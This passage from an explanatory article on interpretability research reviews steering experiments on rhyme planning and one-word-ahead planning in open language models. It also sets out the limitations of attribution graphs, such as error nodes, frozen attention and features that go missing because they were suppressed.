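Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far the position result generalises, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering worked at only one position, at or just before the end of the prompt, where the rhyme word was due next. Steering at the line break did not affect the rhyme. Steering gave the injected word a substantial probability in only two combinations (0.48 and 0.85).

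These prompts left the models no line to plan, so Jacopin also ended prompts at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. With one Gemma 2 transcoder, the injected word became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end didn't change reliably. The features were promoting their word as the next token, so a typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and keeps the poem's own rhyme.

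Jacopin had selected features by their write vectors, a method that favours "say X" features and could miss planning features. In a further test on Gemma 2 2B that didn't rely on features, Jacopin replaced the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. So poor feature selection can't explain the result in that model. Jacopin thinks the result limits where the Haiku finding applies but doesn't refute it.

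#### Larger open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that features in larger Qwen-3 models have some influence on later text. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and amplified those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary rhymes. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With steering still on, the models produced it about as often from the original line as from the rewritten one. The features seem to carry a sound forward without shaping the line to lead to a particular word.

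This result also shows why a changed line isn't enough evidence of planning. In one example from *What's the plan?* (2026), steering Gemma 2 9B towards rhymes in "-ight" changes the earlier words of the line as well as the last one. The paper tests whether those earlier words prepare for the rhyme by regenerating the last word without the context that originally called for that rhyme.

The Qwen study found clearer planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an", which fits the next word, "accountant". Features for "accountant" are already active on "is" and feed "say an" features. Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying them by 5 made "an" more likely, but amplifying random features did not.

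When the researchers froze all the other features, so that the planning features could act only directly, the effects became much weaker. Amplifying the planning features then hurt as often as it helped. The planned word therefore influences "an" largely through the "say an" features. Direct projection can identify the word the model is preparing, but explaining how that word affects the next token requires the graph.

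### What the graphs leave out

All these examples were selected from successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned-word features in about half of the poems.

The substitute for the MLPs is also imperfect, and without error nodes to correct it, it matches the 18-layer model's next token only about half the time. Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 Small reached 59%. When Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in both the corrected substitute and the real model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged over further layers. Edges from late "say X" features to the logits should therefore be more reliable than long paths from the start of the network.

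Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one case, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model attends to a particular token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to a "say Sally" feature and then to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the name had followed "Aunt". Similarly, when a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph can contain a "say B" feature without showing how the model determined that B was correct. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool that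 also traces attention.

The graphs normally show only active features, so they can miss a "say X" feature that mattered because something suppressed it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a correct answer about a familiar person would omit the "can't answer" features, although the answer depends on their being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones.
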